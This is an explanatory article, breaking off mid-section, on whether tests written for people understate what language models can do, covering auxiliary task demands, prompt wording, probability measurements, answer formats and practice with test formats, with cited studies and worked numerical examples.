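# Do tests written for people understate what language models can do, and should measures of real-world behaviour replace them?

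## What does it mean to say that a test puts a language model at a disadvantage?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues. In its basic training, it receives a sequence of words from a very large body of text and tries to predict the next one (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*), repeating this exercise an enormous number of times. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have had further training in answering questions and following instructions. The text a user gives the model is the prompt. Many models now also work inside a scaffold (sometimes called a "harness"), software that builds the prompts, gives the model tools such as a web browser, and runs the model repeatedly until the task is done.

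Developers and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains the question but no worked examples. In few-shot testing, it also contains a few worked examples that show the kind of answer the tester wants. The same model can score differently on the same questions under the two procedures.

Many benchmarks are tests for people, or copy the form of such tests. Some are real exams that testers give to a model more or less unchanged, such as a bar exam or a medical licensing exam. Others are exam-style question sets that researchers wrote with models in mind, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It is one of the common benchmarks on which the US standards agency NIST has analysed the scores of 22 leading models. Psychologists' tests, such as the false-belief test, are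 meant to measure a trait or a mental ability rather than knowledge of a subject. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, illustrate the false-belief test with a boy called Maxi. Somebody moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and the test-taker has to say where Maxi will look for it. Other benchmarks are puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for machines. For years the best known of these was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. In *H-ARC* (2024), average human scores were still above those of the best AI of the time.

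Tests written for people rely on assumptions about whoever takes them. People who write a bar exam assume that a candidate can read the page, knows to mark one box per question, and has not seen the questions beforehand. Nobody needs to check this for each candidate, because it is true of nearly all of them. It may not be true of a language model, so *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) lists the use of benchmarks originally meant for humans among five assumptions that may be holding research back.

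### Capability and performance

A model's performance is what it does on a given test under given conditions, while its capability is what it can do under favourable conditions, whether or not the test shows it. Cognitive scientists make nearly the same distinction between performance and "competence", which Noam Chomsky introduced for language. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

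Passing a test and having the ability it measures can each occur without the other. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails from nerves. They argue that sceptics look for the equivalent of cheating when a language model does well, but hardly anyone looks for the equivalent of nerves when a model does badly.

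*Just aware enough* (2026) adopts a more exact definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. A model has the capability to do something if, under a set of appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". One lucky success is therefore not enough, and a model may have the capability even if it fails because of the setting. The definition also requires that success not be a coincidence, which excludes a model that has merely memorised the answers.

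It is hard to say which test conditions are "appropriate". A prompt that explains the answer format is surely fair, and one that contains the answer is surely not. Worked examples, hints, hours of computing time and extra training on similar problems fall in between, and at some point such help gives the model an ability instead of revealing one it already has. No definition fixes that point. It depends on what the score is for, so two competent testers can agree on every result and still disagree about what a model can do.

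### Fair comparisons between species

Psychologists who study infants and animals faced this problem long before language models were tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their solution, the "species-fair" comparison, to machines. The test should let each creature show what it knows, without an unrelated limitation determining the result. For example, babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that objects fall. When experimenters show them objects that appear to float without support, they stare for longer than they do at objects resting on a surface, so they do expect objects to need support, and dropping toys is a bad test of that expectation.

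Writers on language models tend to use the mirror test as their example of a test that puts its subjects at a disadvantage. In this test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised in 1970, an experimenter marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal then touches or scrapes the mark, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Most species fail, but Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, argue that many of those failures are false negatives. Gorillas generally avoid looking one another in the face, which may stop them from studying their own reflection. Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, lacked this habit and passed. Dogs, which rely mainly on smell, also fail. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* describes an "olfactory mirror" experiment in which dogs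 spent longer investigating their own odour when the experimenters had added another odour to it. Even people can fail. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in which only two of 82 children in Kenya passed or turned their attention to the mark.

A mirror test on cleaner wrasse shows how the choice of materials can hide an ability. These fish eat small parasites, which look like brown specks, off the bodies of other fish. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat in 14 fish, and all 14 scraped their throats when they had a mirror. Six of these fish also received blue and green marks, but none scraped at those. An experimenter who used only blue marks would have reported that the species cannot recognise itself in a mirror.

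Whether the scraping proves self-recognition is disputed. Critics have suggested that the fish feel the mark as well as see it, and in the same study five of nine fish with no experience of mirrors also scraped within two hours, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they must first learn that the reflection is their own. But the dispute is about what a pass means. The colour of the mark is not part of whatever ability the test measures, yet changing the colour alone raised the pass rate from zero to 100%.

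Someone who blames a test-taker's failure on an unrelated obstacle is predicting that the failure will go away when the obstacle is removed. Without a way to check that prediction, the same reasoning could excuse any failure. Researchers who study animals check it by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among humans and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone takes this as good reason to think that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is real.

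Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or fit a version of the task to each. Work on image classifiers illustrates the second. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted, but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the people's choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict.

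### What can get in the way

An auxiliary factor is something a test requires or restricts that affects the score but isn't part of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf sort the auxiliary factors that affect language models into three groups.

Task demands are extra things that a test-taker has to do to show an ability. To test whether a model tracks English grammar, a tester can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence, 1 or 2. Or the tester can check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability to. The two methods give different results, and models often do better when the tester compares probabilities. Answering a question about grammar takes an additional skill, much as most people find it harder to explain a rule than to follow it.

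A test can also put a model at a disadvantage by limiting its computation. A model that has to answer immediately can do only so much processing, and the same model may succeed if it can first write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that refines its internal state over a variable number of rounds without writing anything down. One test sentence concerned somebody making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, who had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", but with more rounds and no other change it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct.

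The remaining group is interference between mechanisms inside the model. The evidence comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which, as on a clock face, 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such a network can form a general method for these sums while it still holds memorised answers, which spoil its results on new sums until later training removes them. This interference is harder to connect with ordinary testing than the other two groups, because a tester cannot remove it by rewriting the prompt and has to look inside the network to find it.

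People disagree about which demands are auxiliary in a given case. Language models have done well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that scores fell when they shuffled the order of the alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without tools, and that counting is not analogy. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues, on the principle that a demand is auxiliary if the failure arises in parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. The principle is sensible but hard to apply without knowing what each part does. Keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar sequence is also, arguably, part of what makes an analogy general.

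### A worked example

Invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose that a model reads a task as its authors intended 90% of the time, can do the task 80% of the time, and gives its answer in a form that the scoring program accepts 90% of the time. If the three are independent, its score is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

or about 65%. The ability that the test is meant to measure is 80%. Two small obstacles, neither of which would look alarming alone, have cost the model 15 points.

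Now make the test multiple choice, with four options, and suppose that every failure of any kind turns into a random guess. A quarter of the failures then score as correct:

0.648 + (0.352 × 0.25) = 0.736,

or about 74%. The guesses have hidden more than half of the loss. For a weaker model they do more than that.

| True ability | Score without guessing | Score with guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 74% |
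| 60% | 49% | 61% |
| 40% | 32% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 25% |

With these numbers, the multiple-choice test understates any model whose ability is above about 64% and overstates any model below it. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 12. It can also reverse their order. A model with an ability of 75% and no trouble with reading or format would score 81%, ahead of the more able model at 74%. The usual correction for guessing, which subtracts the chance level and rescales, turns 74% into 65% rather than the model's true ability, because it doesn't account for misread questions and rejected answers.

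In practice, a model that misreads a question may give a confident wrong answer instead of a guess, and many scoring programs give no credit for an answer in the wrong format.

The example also separates two meanings of "disadvantage". The model scores below its own ability, and it scores below a person of equal ability. A person with the same 80% ability who reads the task correctly 98% of the time and fills in the form correctly 99% of the time would score 78% without guessing, compared with the model's 65%. This difference in scores at equal ability is a failure of what psychologists call measurement invariance.

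Human averages need the same scrutiny as model scores, because they also measure performance under particular conditions. The scores in *H-ARC* came from paid internet workers, and the paper notes that different pay, tighter time limits or a broader sample might have changed them. The answer key can also be a problem. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's answers to questions from nine benchmarks on social and common-sense reasoning matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, the match was 45%, where chance is 50%, so a model that answered as most people do would lose marks.

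### Three separate claims

People who object to human tests for language models often run three claims together.

One claim is that human tests understate what models can do. This claim is about particular tests and particular models, and one good experiment can establish it for a single case. Researchers remove the auxiliary factor, without helping the model with the ability itself, and see whether the score rises.

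A stronger claim is that human tests do this systematically, so that across many tests and models the errors run mostly in one direction. A list of cases in which a model did better after a change of prompt cannot show that. Those cases have to be weighed against everything that pushes scores up, including lucky guesses and contamination, which is the presence of the test questions or their answers in the training data. Millière and Rathkopf conclude only that a model's successes and failures can both be explained away, which leaves the direction of the average error undecided.

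The last claim, that measures of models in actual use (field measures) should replace human tests, does not follow from the other two. Someone who thinks that exams badly understate ability might want better exams instead, and there is just as much reason to want evidence from the workplace if exams overstate it. Field measures also have auxiliary factors of their own, such as users who word their requests badly or bring the model only the easy parts of their work. Ying and colleagues complain that current benchmarks rely on simplified tasks unlike anything in real life, and they recommend that researchers build better benchmarks.

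## Can the wording and answer format of a human test hide what a model can do?

A person taking an exam knows it is an exam and usually wants to pass. A base model, which is a language model that has had only its basic training, just continues the text it is given. A question could plausibly be followed by the right answer, but also by a second question, a wrong answer from a confused student, or a change of subject. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the wording made some other continuation more likely.

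### Food at the end of the maze

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) turned this into a general argument against measuring ability with prompts. The post is an unfinished draft that its author no longer fully endorsed when it appeared. It mostly concerns GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020.

Nostalgebraist argues that prompting tends to "vastly underestimate" what a model knows how to do. An experimenter can test whether a mouse knows its way through a maze by putting food at the end, because a mouse that wants the food will go to it if it knows the way. A prompt gives a base model no comparable incentive. The model was trained to predict how texts continue, and the people who wrote those texts were often ignorant, careless or joking. To predict them well, it has to reproduce their mistakes in the right places. Once a text contains one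 error, further errors may even become the better prediction, because the writer now looks like someone who makes them.

The reasoning doesn't justify the word "vastly." Predicting text is different from answering correctly, so a prompt can hide a model's ability, but only an experiment can measure how much.

To reveal an ability that a test's wording or format hides, a researcher can train the model further on examples of the task with their correct answers (fine-tuning), or build it into a larger program that earns a reward for succeeding. Either way, the training signal specifies exactly what counts as success, and an ability that helps will usually show in the results. Nostalgebraist calls this "ecological evaluation", a confusing name because the method has little to do with whether a test resembles real life.

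One objection is that fine-tuning might teach the model the ability rather than reveal it. Nostalgebraist replies that researchers can get the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the model's "bias terms", a small set of numbers that make patterns the model already recognises more or less prominent. This reply is fair when the training is light, but it becomes weaker as the number of training examples grows.

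### Two biases that point in opposite directions

A score from a prompt depends on both how well the model guesses what the task is and how well it does it. Nostalgebraist concludes that people underestimate what a model can do, because some failures are only failures to guess the task. Nostalgebraist also concludes that people overestimate how much models improve with size, because larger models are better at guessing the task too, and they credit the whole gain to doing it better.

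In an invented example, a small model correctly guesses what the task is half the time and can do it 60% of the time, so it scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. A large model guesses correctly 90% of the time and can do the task 70% of the time, so it scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. The test understates the small model's ability by 30 points and the large model's by seven, which makes the large model look more than twice as able when the real difference is ten points.

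OpenAI researchers asked models of various sizes about the first and second US presidents, and reported that models with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) answered "George Washington" for every president. Models got the order right only at about 3 billion parameters. In the post, Nostalgebraist instead gave models a list of presidents with their dates in office and checked their predictions for each next name. Small versions of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, often had the right name among their ten most likely guesses. The small models therefore held more information than the question-and-answer format brought out, but they may still have been unable to answer the original question, since continuing a famous list is easier and a place in the top ten is a lenient standard.

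The larger case compares GPT-3 with BERT, an older kind of model that researchers normally fine-tune for each task. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 with prompts that typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples. On most tasks it did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller. Nostalgebraist thought that either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts revealed, or a 500-fold increase in size had added hardly any intelligence. Nostalgebraist wrote that "no one knows" which is true, and that more prompting could not settle it. The comparison is slightly uneven because BERT generally had more than 100 examples to learn from, though on some tasks it had only a few hundred.

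In November 2021 nostalgebraist corrected the claim that "no one knows" how to put food in the maze for GPT models, because a paper from March of that year had already found a way. The method, P-tuning, is a form of prompt tuning. Training adjusts numbers that the model receives alongside the question, so nobody has to find the right words. With P-tuning, GPT models did about as well as BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, so the original puzzle about GPT-3 stayed open.

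A commenter asked why training should be more reliable than prompting, since it might also fail to bring out an ability the model has. Nostalgebraist agreed that training gives only a lower bound on ability, but thought this was true of every test. When a model leaves a useful ability unused, though, using it would increase the reward, so training tends to bring it out. Failure after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence that the model lacks an ability than failure after one prompt, but it still isn't proof.

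### What worked examples tell a model

OpenAI found that GPT-3 did better when the prompt contained more worked examples, and described this as "meta-learning". Many readers took this to mean that the model learned new tasks on the spot. Translation makes that reading doubtful, because nobody learns French from ten pairs of sentences. A model that translates French well after ten examples must already have been able to translate it.

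Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the wording of the request. They had two GPT-3 models of different sizes, Babbage and Curie, translate a standard set of French sentences into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely the words of a translation match those of a reference translation. They first repeated OpenAI's prompts as exactly as they could. Then they tried a much plainer format, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line. In another prompt, they wrote that a masterful French translator "flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

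| Prompt | Babbage (smaller) | Curie (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain labels, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Changing the labels raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 33.3 without giving the model any information about French. Once the labels were clear, adding ten examples barely raised the score further, and adding a single example lowered it. The outputs suggested that the model treated the single example as the start of a story and carried its meaning into the next translation.

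The blogger janus extended this work in a post that nostalgebraist describes. With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, the model often produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. An average score cannot distinguish a model that always translates badly from one that translates well but often doesn't attempt the task. Janus's results seemed to confirm that when the model did attempt a translation, it was as accurate without examples as with them. This suggests that the model could already translate, and the examples mainly made clear that it should.

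This is good evidence that one poorly chosen prompt hid an ability, but it covers only one language pair. Reynolds and McDonell also could not fully reproduce OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for a model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie. That is higher than any score in the table, so a large number of examples may have helped in a way that clear labels did not.

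In a reply to nostalgebraist's post, janus reported a more striking result for sorting. GPT-3 correctly sorted lists of five whole numbers 28% of the time after a plain description of the task and 50% of the time after ten worked examples. It succeeded 76% of the time when the prompt imitated the documentation of a computer program, even though that prompt contained no examples and no extra information about how to sort.

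A tester who had tried only the first prompt would have put the model's ability at 28%. It is less clear whether 76% is the right figure. Nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no general sorting method and was drawing on compressed memories of many programming tutorials that showed short lists before and after sorting. On that view, the skill's dependence on wording was a sign that it was shallow. Janus thought the model had learned the deep pattern but failed to reach it in some contexts. Testing longer lists and unfamiliar kinds of items would help decide between these views, since only a general method should carry over to them.

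When a person searches for better prompts, nostalgebraist points out, the final score depends partly on that person, who knows the language and the task and may work harder for a new model than for an old one. Janus accepted this but expected software to take over the search. Janus also argued that people who had used GPT-3 for a long time understood its abilities and flaws much better than those who had only read papers about its scores.

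### Asking for a judgment or reading the probabilities

Grammar allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can read a base model's probabilities for two sentences directly and set them against its answers. For a sentence of *n* words, the model's probability for the whole is the product of its probabilities for each word given the words before it. Researchers usually add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word *n* | all earlier words).

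"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" differ only in the verb, so a preference for shorter sentences or rare subjects cannot explain why a model gives the correct one a higher total probability.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this direct method with three ways of asking. They tested three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. One experiment used 735 pairs of sentences like the one above. For the direct method, they compared the probabilities of the two sentences. For the others, they asked the model whether each sentence was good English, or which of the pair was better, 1 or 2. Further experiments covered predicting the last word of a sentence and judging, for example, whether an archer is more likely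 to release an arrow or an interview.

Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Every model that scored above chance did worse when asked about one sentence at a time than when asked to choose between two. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the less its answers agreed with the probabilities. There were a few exceptions in English, such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted final words best when it received an instruction. In a small trial in Chinese, one GPT-3.5 model picked the grammatical sentence 80% of the time when asked, but 60% of the time when its probabilities were compared. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may have needed the extra Chinese text in the question before it could score Chinese sentences properly. So reading the probabilities doesn't measure ability alone either, because it has auxiliary factors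 of its own.

Some linguists had drawn strong conclusions from asking models questions. One team prompted GPT-3 for grammar judgments and reported "a critical lack of understanding" of even common words. Another linguist, Roni Katzir, argued that a model's behaviour is the same as its competence because a model, unlike a person who stumbles over a sentence, cannot use more time to recover. Hu and Levy answer that the probabilities a model assigns to text can reflect knowledge it fails to use when answering a question. They add that worked examples, or a chance to write out the reasoning, sometimes correct a model's errors, which suggests that not every error comes from missing knowledge.

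How useful this is depends on the purpose of the test. A linguist who wants to know what a model has learned from text should care about the probabilities, but someone who wants a proofreader needs a model that can answer when asked, and a preference that shows up only in the probabilities doesn't help them. The direct method is also unavailable for many models. It requires word probabilities, which OpenAI stopped providing for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, and had never provided for its chat models.

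### Smaller models lose more

Nostalgebraist's second bias implies that awkward tests should lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. Developmental psychologists have long said the same of children, who may fail a task because they don't understand the question or can't hold all its parts in memory. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the prediction on 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

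They compared asking a model about language with reading its probabilities, as in Hu and Levy's work. They also compared having a model produce an answer with having it choose from a fixed set, and they measured the choice by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. This second comparison used number patterns and trick problems such as: "A chair and a coat together cost $13 ..." The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.

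Hu and Frank called the difference in performance between the easier and the harder method the "demand gap". When results were accuracies, they measured the gap in log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 70% to 90% is a gap of 1.35, while a rise from 50% to 70% is 0.85.

The gap tended to shrink as models grew. This interaction between size and method was statistically significant for number patterns (p = 0.009), for word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the trick problems, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. The Pythia models mostly did not show the pattern. They were trained on 207 billion word pieces, while the other families whose training data is known were trained on 2 trillion or more. The researchers also tested one 7-billion-parameter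 model, OLMo, on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The easier methods showed each ability earlier.

The number-pattern results are weaker evidence than the grammar and word-prediction results, because guessing may explain part of the shrinking gap. A model that can't solve any of the problems scores close to zero when it has to produce an answer, but 50% when it chooses between two. If a model can solve 10% of the problems and guesses the rest, it will score 10% in one format and 55% in the other. A model that can solve 90% will score 90% and 95%. The gap between formats is therefore 45 points for the weaker model and five for the stronger one, or 2.4 and 0.75 in log odds, although neither had any trouble with the format. Adding more options reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The grammar comparison avoids the problem because guessing gives 50%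 under both methods. Word prediction also avoids it, because the researchers compared the probability of the correct word and offered no options.

### Multiple choice and free answers

Some multiple-choice benchmarks label the options with letters and require the model to answer with a letter, instead of comparing the probabilities of whole answers. The model must then also connect each option's content to its label, and may fail at that step. On Hu and Frank's grammar pairs, the Pythia and OLMo models did not score appreciably above chance when prompted to answer 1 or 2.

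A model's preference for one answer position can hide its ability or make it look more able than it is. If a model always answers "1", it will score exactly 50% on pairs shown in both orders, however well it can judge grammar. Both of the grammar studies averaged over the two orders for this reason. If a tester shows each pair in only one order, the score depends on the answer key. The same model scores 70% if the right answer comes first in 70% of the pairs, and 30% if it comes first in 30%.

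Worked examples can introduce preferences too. *A Complete Introduction to Prompt Engineering For Large Language Models* describes research in which models favoured answers that were frequent in the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in the training data. Correcting for some of these preferences raised accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points, without teaching the models anything about the task.

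The options can also help a model that could not have answered without them. It might guess correctly by luck, or find the answer from the options without using the question. For example, a physics item might offer "4 metres per second", "4 metres", "40 metres per second" and "0.4 metres per second". Somebody who has not seen the question can still pick the first, because each wrong option seems to be a copy of it with one part changed. A tester can look for such clues by deleting the questions and checking whether the score stays above chance. If it does, either the options give the answer away or the model recognises the item from its training data. The model may still use the question when it has one, but its normal score no longer shows that it needed to.

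A free answer removes the letters, the position effects and the clues, but it has to be graded, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. BLEU does this mechanically, so it gives a good translation a lower score if the wording differs from the reference. For the number patterns, Hu and Frank cut off each response at its closing bracket and checked the digits, which is safe because only one set of digits is right. For the trick problems, they read the responses themselves and labelled each one as correct, tempting or neither. A strict program may reject "a dollar fifty" for "$1.50", which a person would accept. A lenient grader may pass an answer that mentions the right figure before reaching a wrong conclusion.

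Free answers are sometimes easier for models than multiple choice. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting. When a question has one short, checkable answer, a free answer is usually the better measure of whether the model can find it. When many answers are acceptable, multiple choice risks errors from the options, while free answers risk errors from the grader.

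### Practice with the test format

Practising on past papers helps people in exams partly because they become familiar with the format. Developers have increasingly given models the same kind of practice, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It includes putting questions and answers into the basic training text, and choosing the mixture of training text by its effect on benchmark scores. It differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any question from the test itself.

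They compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two popular benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. GSM8K has school maths problems that take several steps, and the model works out a number with no options to choose from. The researchers split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, since around then developers began to describe such practice in their reports. A regression then separated the effect of age from the effect of computing power:

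accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*.

Here *C* is the computing power used in basic training, *c* is the amount below which models only guess, and *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same *C*.

That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same test-like material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or about 600,000 maths problems. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, whose advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark. The researchers also created a similar gap between copies of the same older models by fine-tuning one copy of each and leaving the other alone. The gap closed when they fine-tuned both copies further.

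| Difference in average score, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, before fine-tuning | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after all had equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after both had further practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The tests may have understated what the older models could do, or the fine-tuning may have taught them something new. The second explanation is hard to rule out for GSM8K, because training on 600,000 maths problems can teach a model maths as well as the format. It is less likely for MMLU, where the practice questions came from other tests.

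The same study includes a better test of the format alone. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (grade-school questions, unrelated to the coloured-grid puzzles of the same name) and HellaSwag (common sense), normally take a model's answer to be the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this scoring. The researchers then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with all four options listed, and the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU. The content had not changed, so the older models were losing points because of the format. This is close to the experiment needed to test whether a format hides ability, and it supports that claim for base models from before late 2023 on lettered multiple choice.

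Test format also bears on a dispute about whether models' abilities jump suddenly as they grow. Nostalgebraist had argued that larger models improve gradually at nearly everything. In a later review under *larger language models may disappoint you*, a reader objected that PaLM, a very large Google model, seemed to show jumps on about a quarter of the tasks in a collection called BIG-bench. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such jumps fade as models get more practice with the test task. With such practice, small models that had seemed to be guessing on MMLU began to score above chance, and their scores then rose smoothly with computing power. Some apparent jumps in ability therefore occur when models become able to handle the format.

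### How much is left in models that follow instructions?

The first step of nostalgebraist's argument is weaker for chatbots than for base models, because chatbots learn from many further training examples that a question calls for an answer. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2022) gives early evidence of this effect. It suggests that GPT-3 did poorly without worked examples partly because the prompts looked unlike its training text. On reading comprehension, GPT-3 averaged 63.7 without examples and 72.6 with them. FLAN, a somewhat smaller model that Google had fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, averaged 77.4 without any. The fine-tuning may also have made FLAN better at reading, so we can't attribute the whole difference to wording.

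Training of this kind did not remove the problem at once. In Hu and Levy's study, all three Flan-T5 models had been fine-tuned on a large collection of instructions, and two of the three OpenAI models had also been fine-tuned. They still generally did worse when asked about a sentence than when scored directly on the probabilities they assigned. Hu and Frank tested only base models, so their results are weak evidence about chatbots.

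In the most recent direct evidence, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their experiments on 36 instruction-trained and chat models and got much the same results. Learning to follow instructions in general did not fully substitute for practice with the particular kind of test. Extra practice helped models trained after November 2023 comparatively little, so the familiar format of a benchmark like MMLU no longer hid much of what those models could do.

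This probably also holds for the leading models of 2026, which have had far more practice of every kind. But that is an inference, because outsiders cannot easily run the same checks on them. Developers of closed models seldom reveal the word probabilities or the amount of computing power that the comparisons require. The inference also covers only formats that developers have trained for. A psychologist who gives a chatbot a questionnaire or puzzle in an unusual layout cannot rely on that inference, and should try several wordings, change the order of the options, and report the whole range of scores.

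## What changes when models get the instructions, thinking time and tools that people get?

Before a psychology experiment begins, the experimenter usually explains the task, runs a few practice rounds and corrects mistakes. Researchers who give the same test to a model often skip all of this. If the model then scores lower than people, the cause may be the difference in preparation.

### Nested sentences

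In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and verb, "man … holds", is nested inside another, "keys … are". Many linguists regard the ability to nest phrases in this way as central to human language.

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 could keep track of both subject-verb pairs. At each verb, they compared the model's probabilities for the right and wrong forms, such as "holds" and "hold".

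| Sentence | Verb | GPT-2's errors |
|---|---|---|
| The keys that the man **holds** … | inner | close to 0% |
| The keys that the man holds **are** … | outer | close to 0% for the largest model, up to 20% for the others |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets **holds** … | inner | more than 50% |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets holds **are** … | outer | less than 50% |

The models almost never got the inner verb wrong until three words were added to the sentence, and then they got it wrong more than half the time. This happened only when the inner subject was singular and stood between two plural nouns, which apparently drew the models towards the plural "hold".

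People had done better in an earlier experiment in Italian, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance. The paper traced the same failure in an older kind of network to its cause. A very small group of units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural, and once they were in use for the outer subject, none were left for the inner one. Lakretz and colleagues had no such explanation for GPT-2, so the test scores were their only evidence that it lacked the ability.

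The people in the Italian experiment had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière describes how Andrew Lampinen corrected for this by showing Chinchilla, a later and larger model, several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Millière and Rathkopf add that it also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that even trained people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the hardest sentences.

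Chinchilla's size doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2 and did no better than chance on the hard sentences when given no examples. As with translation, the model can't have learned the language from a few examples, though it might have learned to ignore the nearest noun. People might have learned the same trick from the practice rounds. Lampinen's result therefore removes the evidence that people are better than models at this task, but it leaves open whether they handle nesting the same way.

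### Letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet

The dispute over letter puzzles is harder to settle because the researchers who helped the model changed two things at once. The dispute began in 2023, when Taylor Webb and two colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most kinds of letter puzzle. Hodel and West replied in *Response* (2023) with altered puzzles that were less likely to resemble anything in the training data.

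Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of this kind on about 260 people and three GPT models. They moved between two and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high while the models' fell sharply. On complex puzzles, both did badly even with the normal alphabet.

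One shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", the last letter has moved one place along, so "b f z t" should become "b f z n". In a harder version the last letter moves two places, and the answer is "b f z j".

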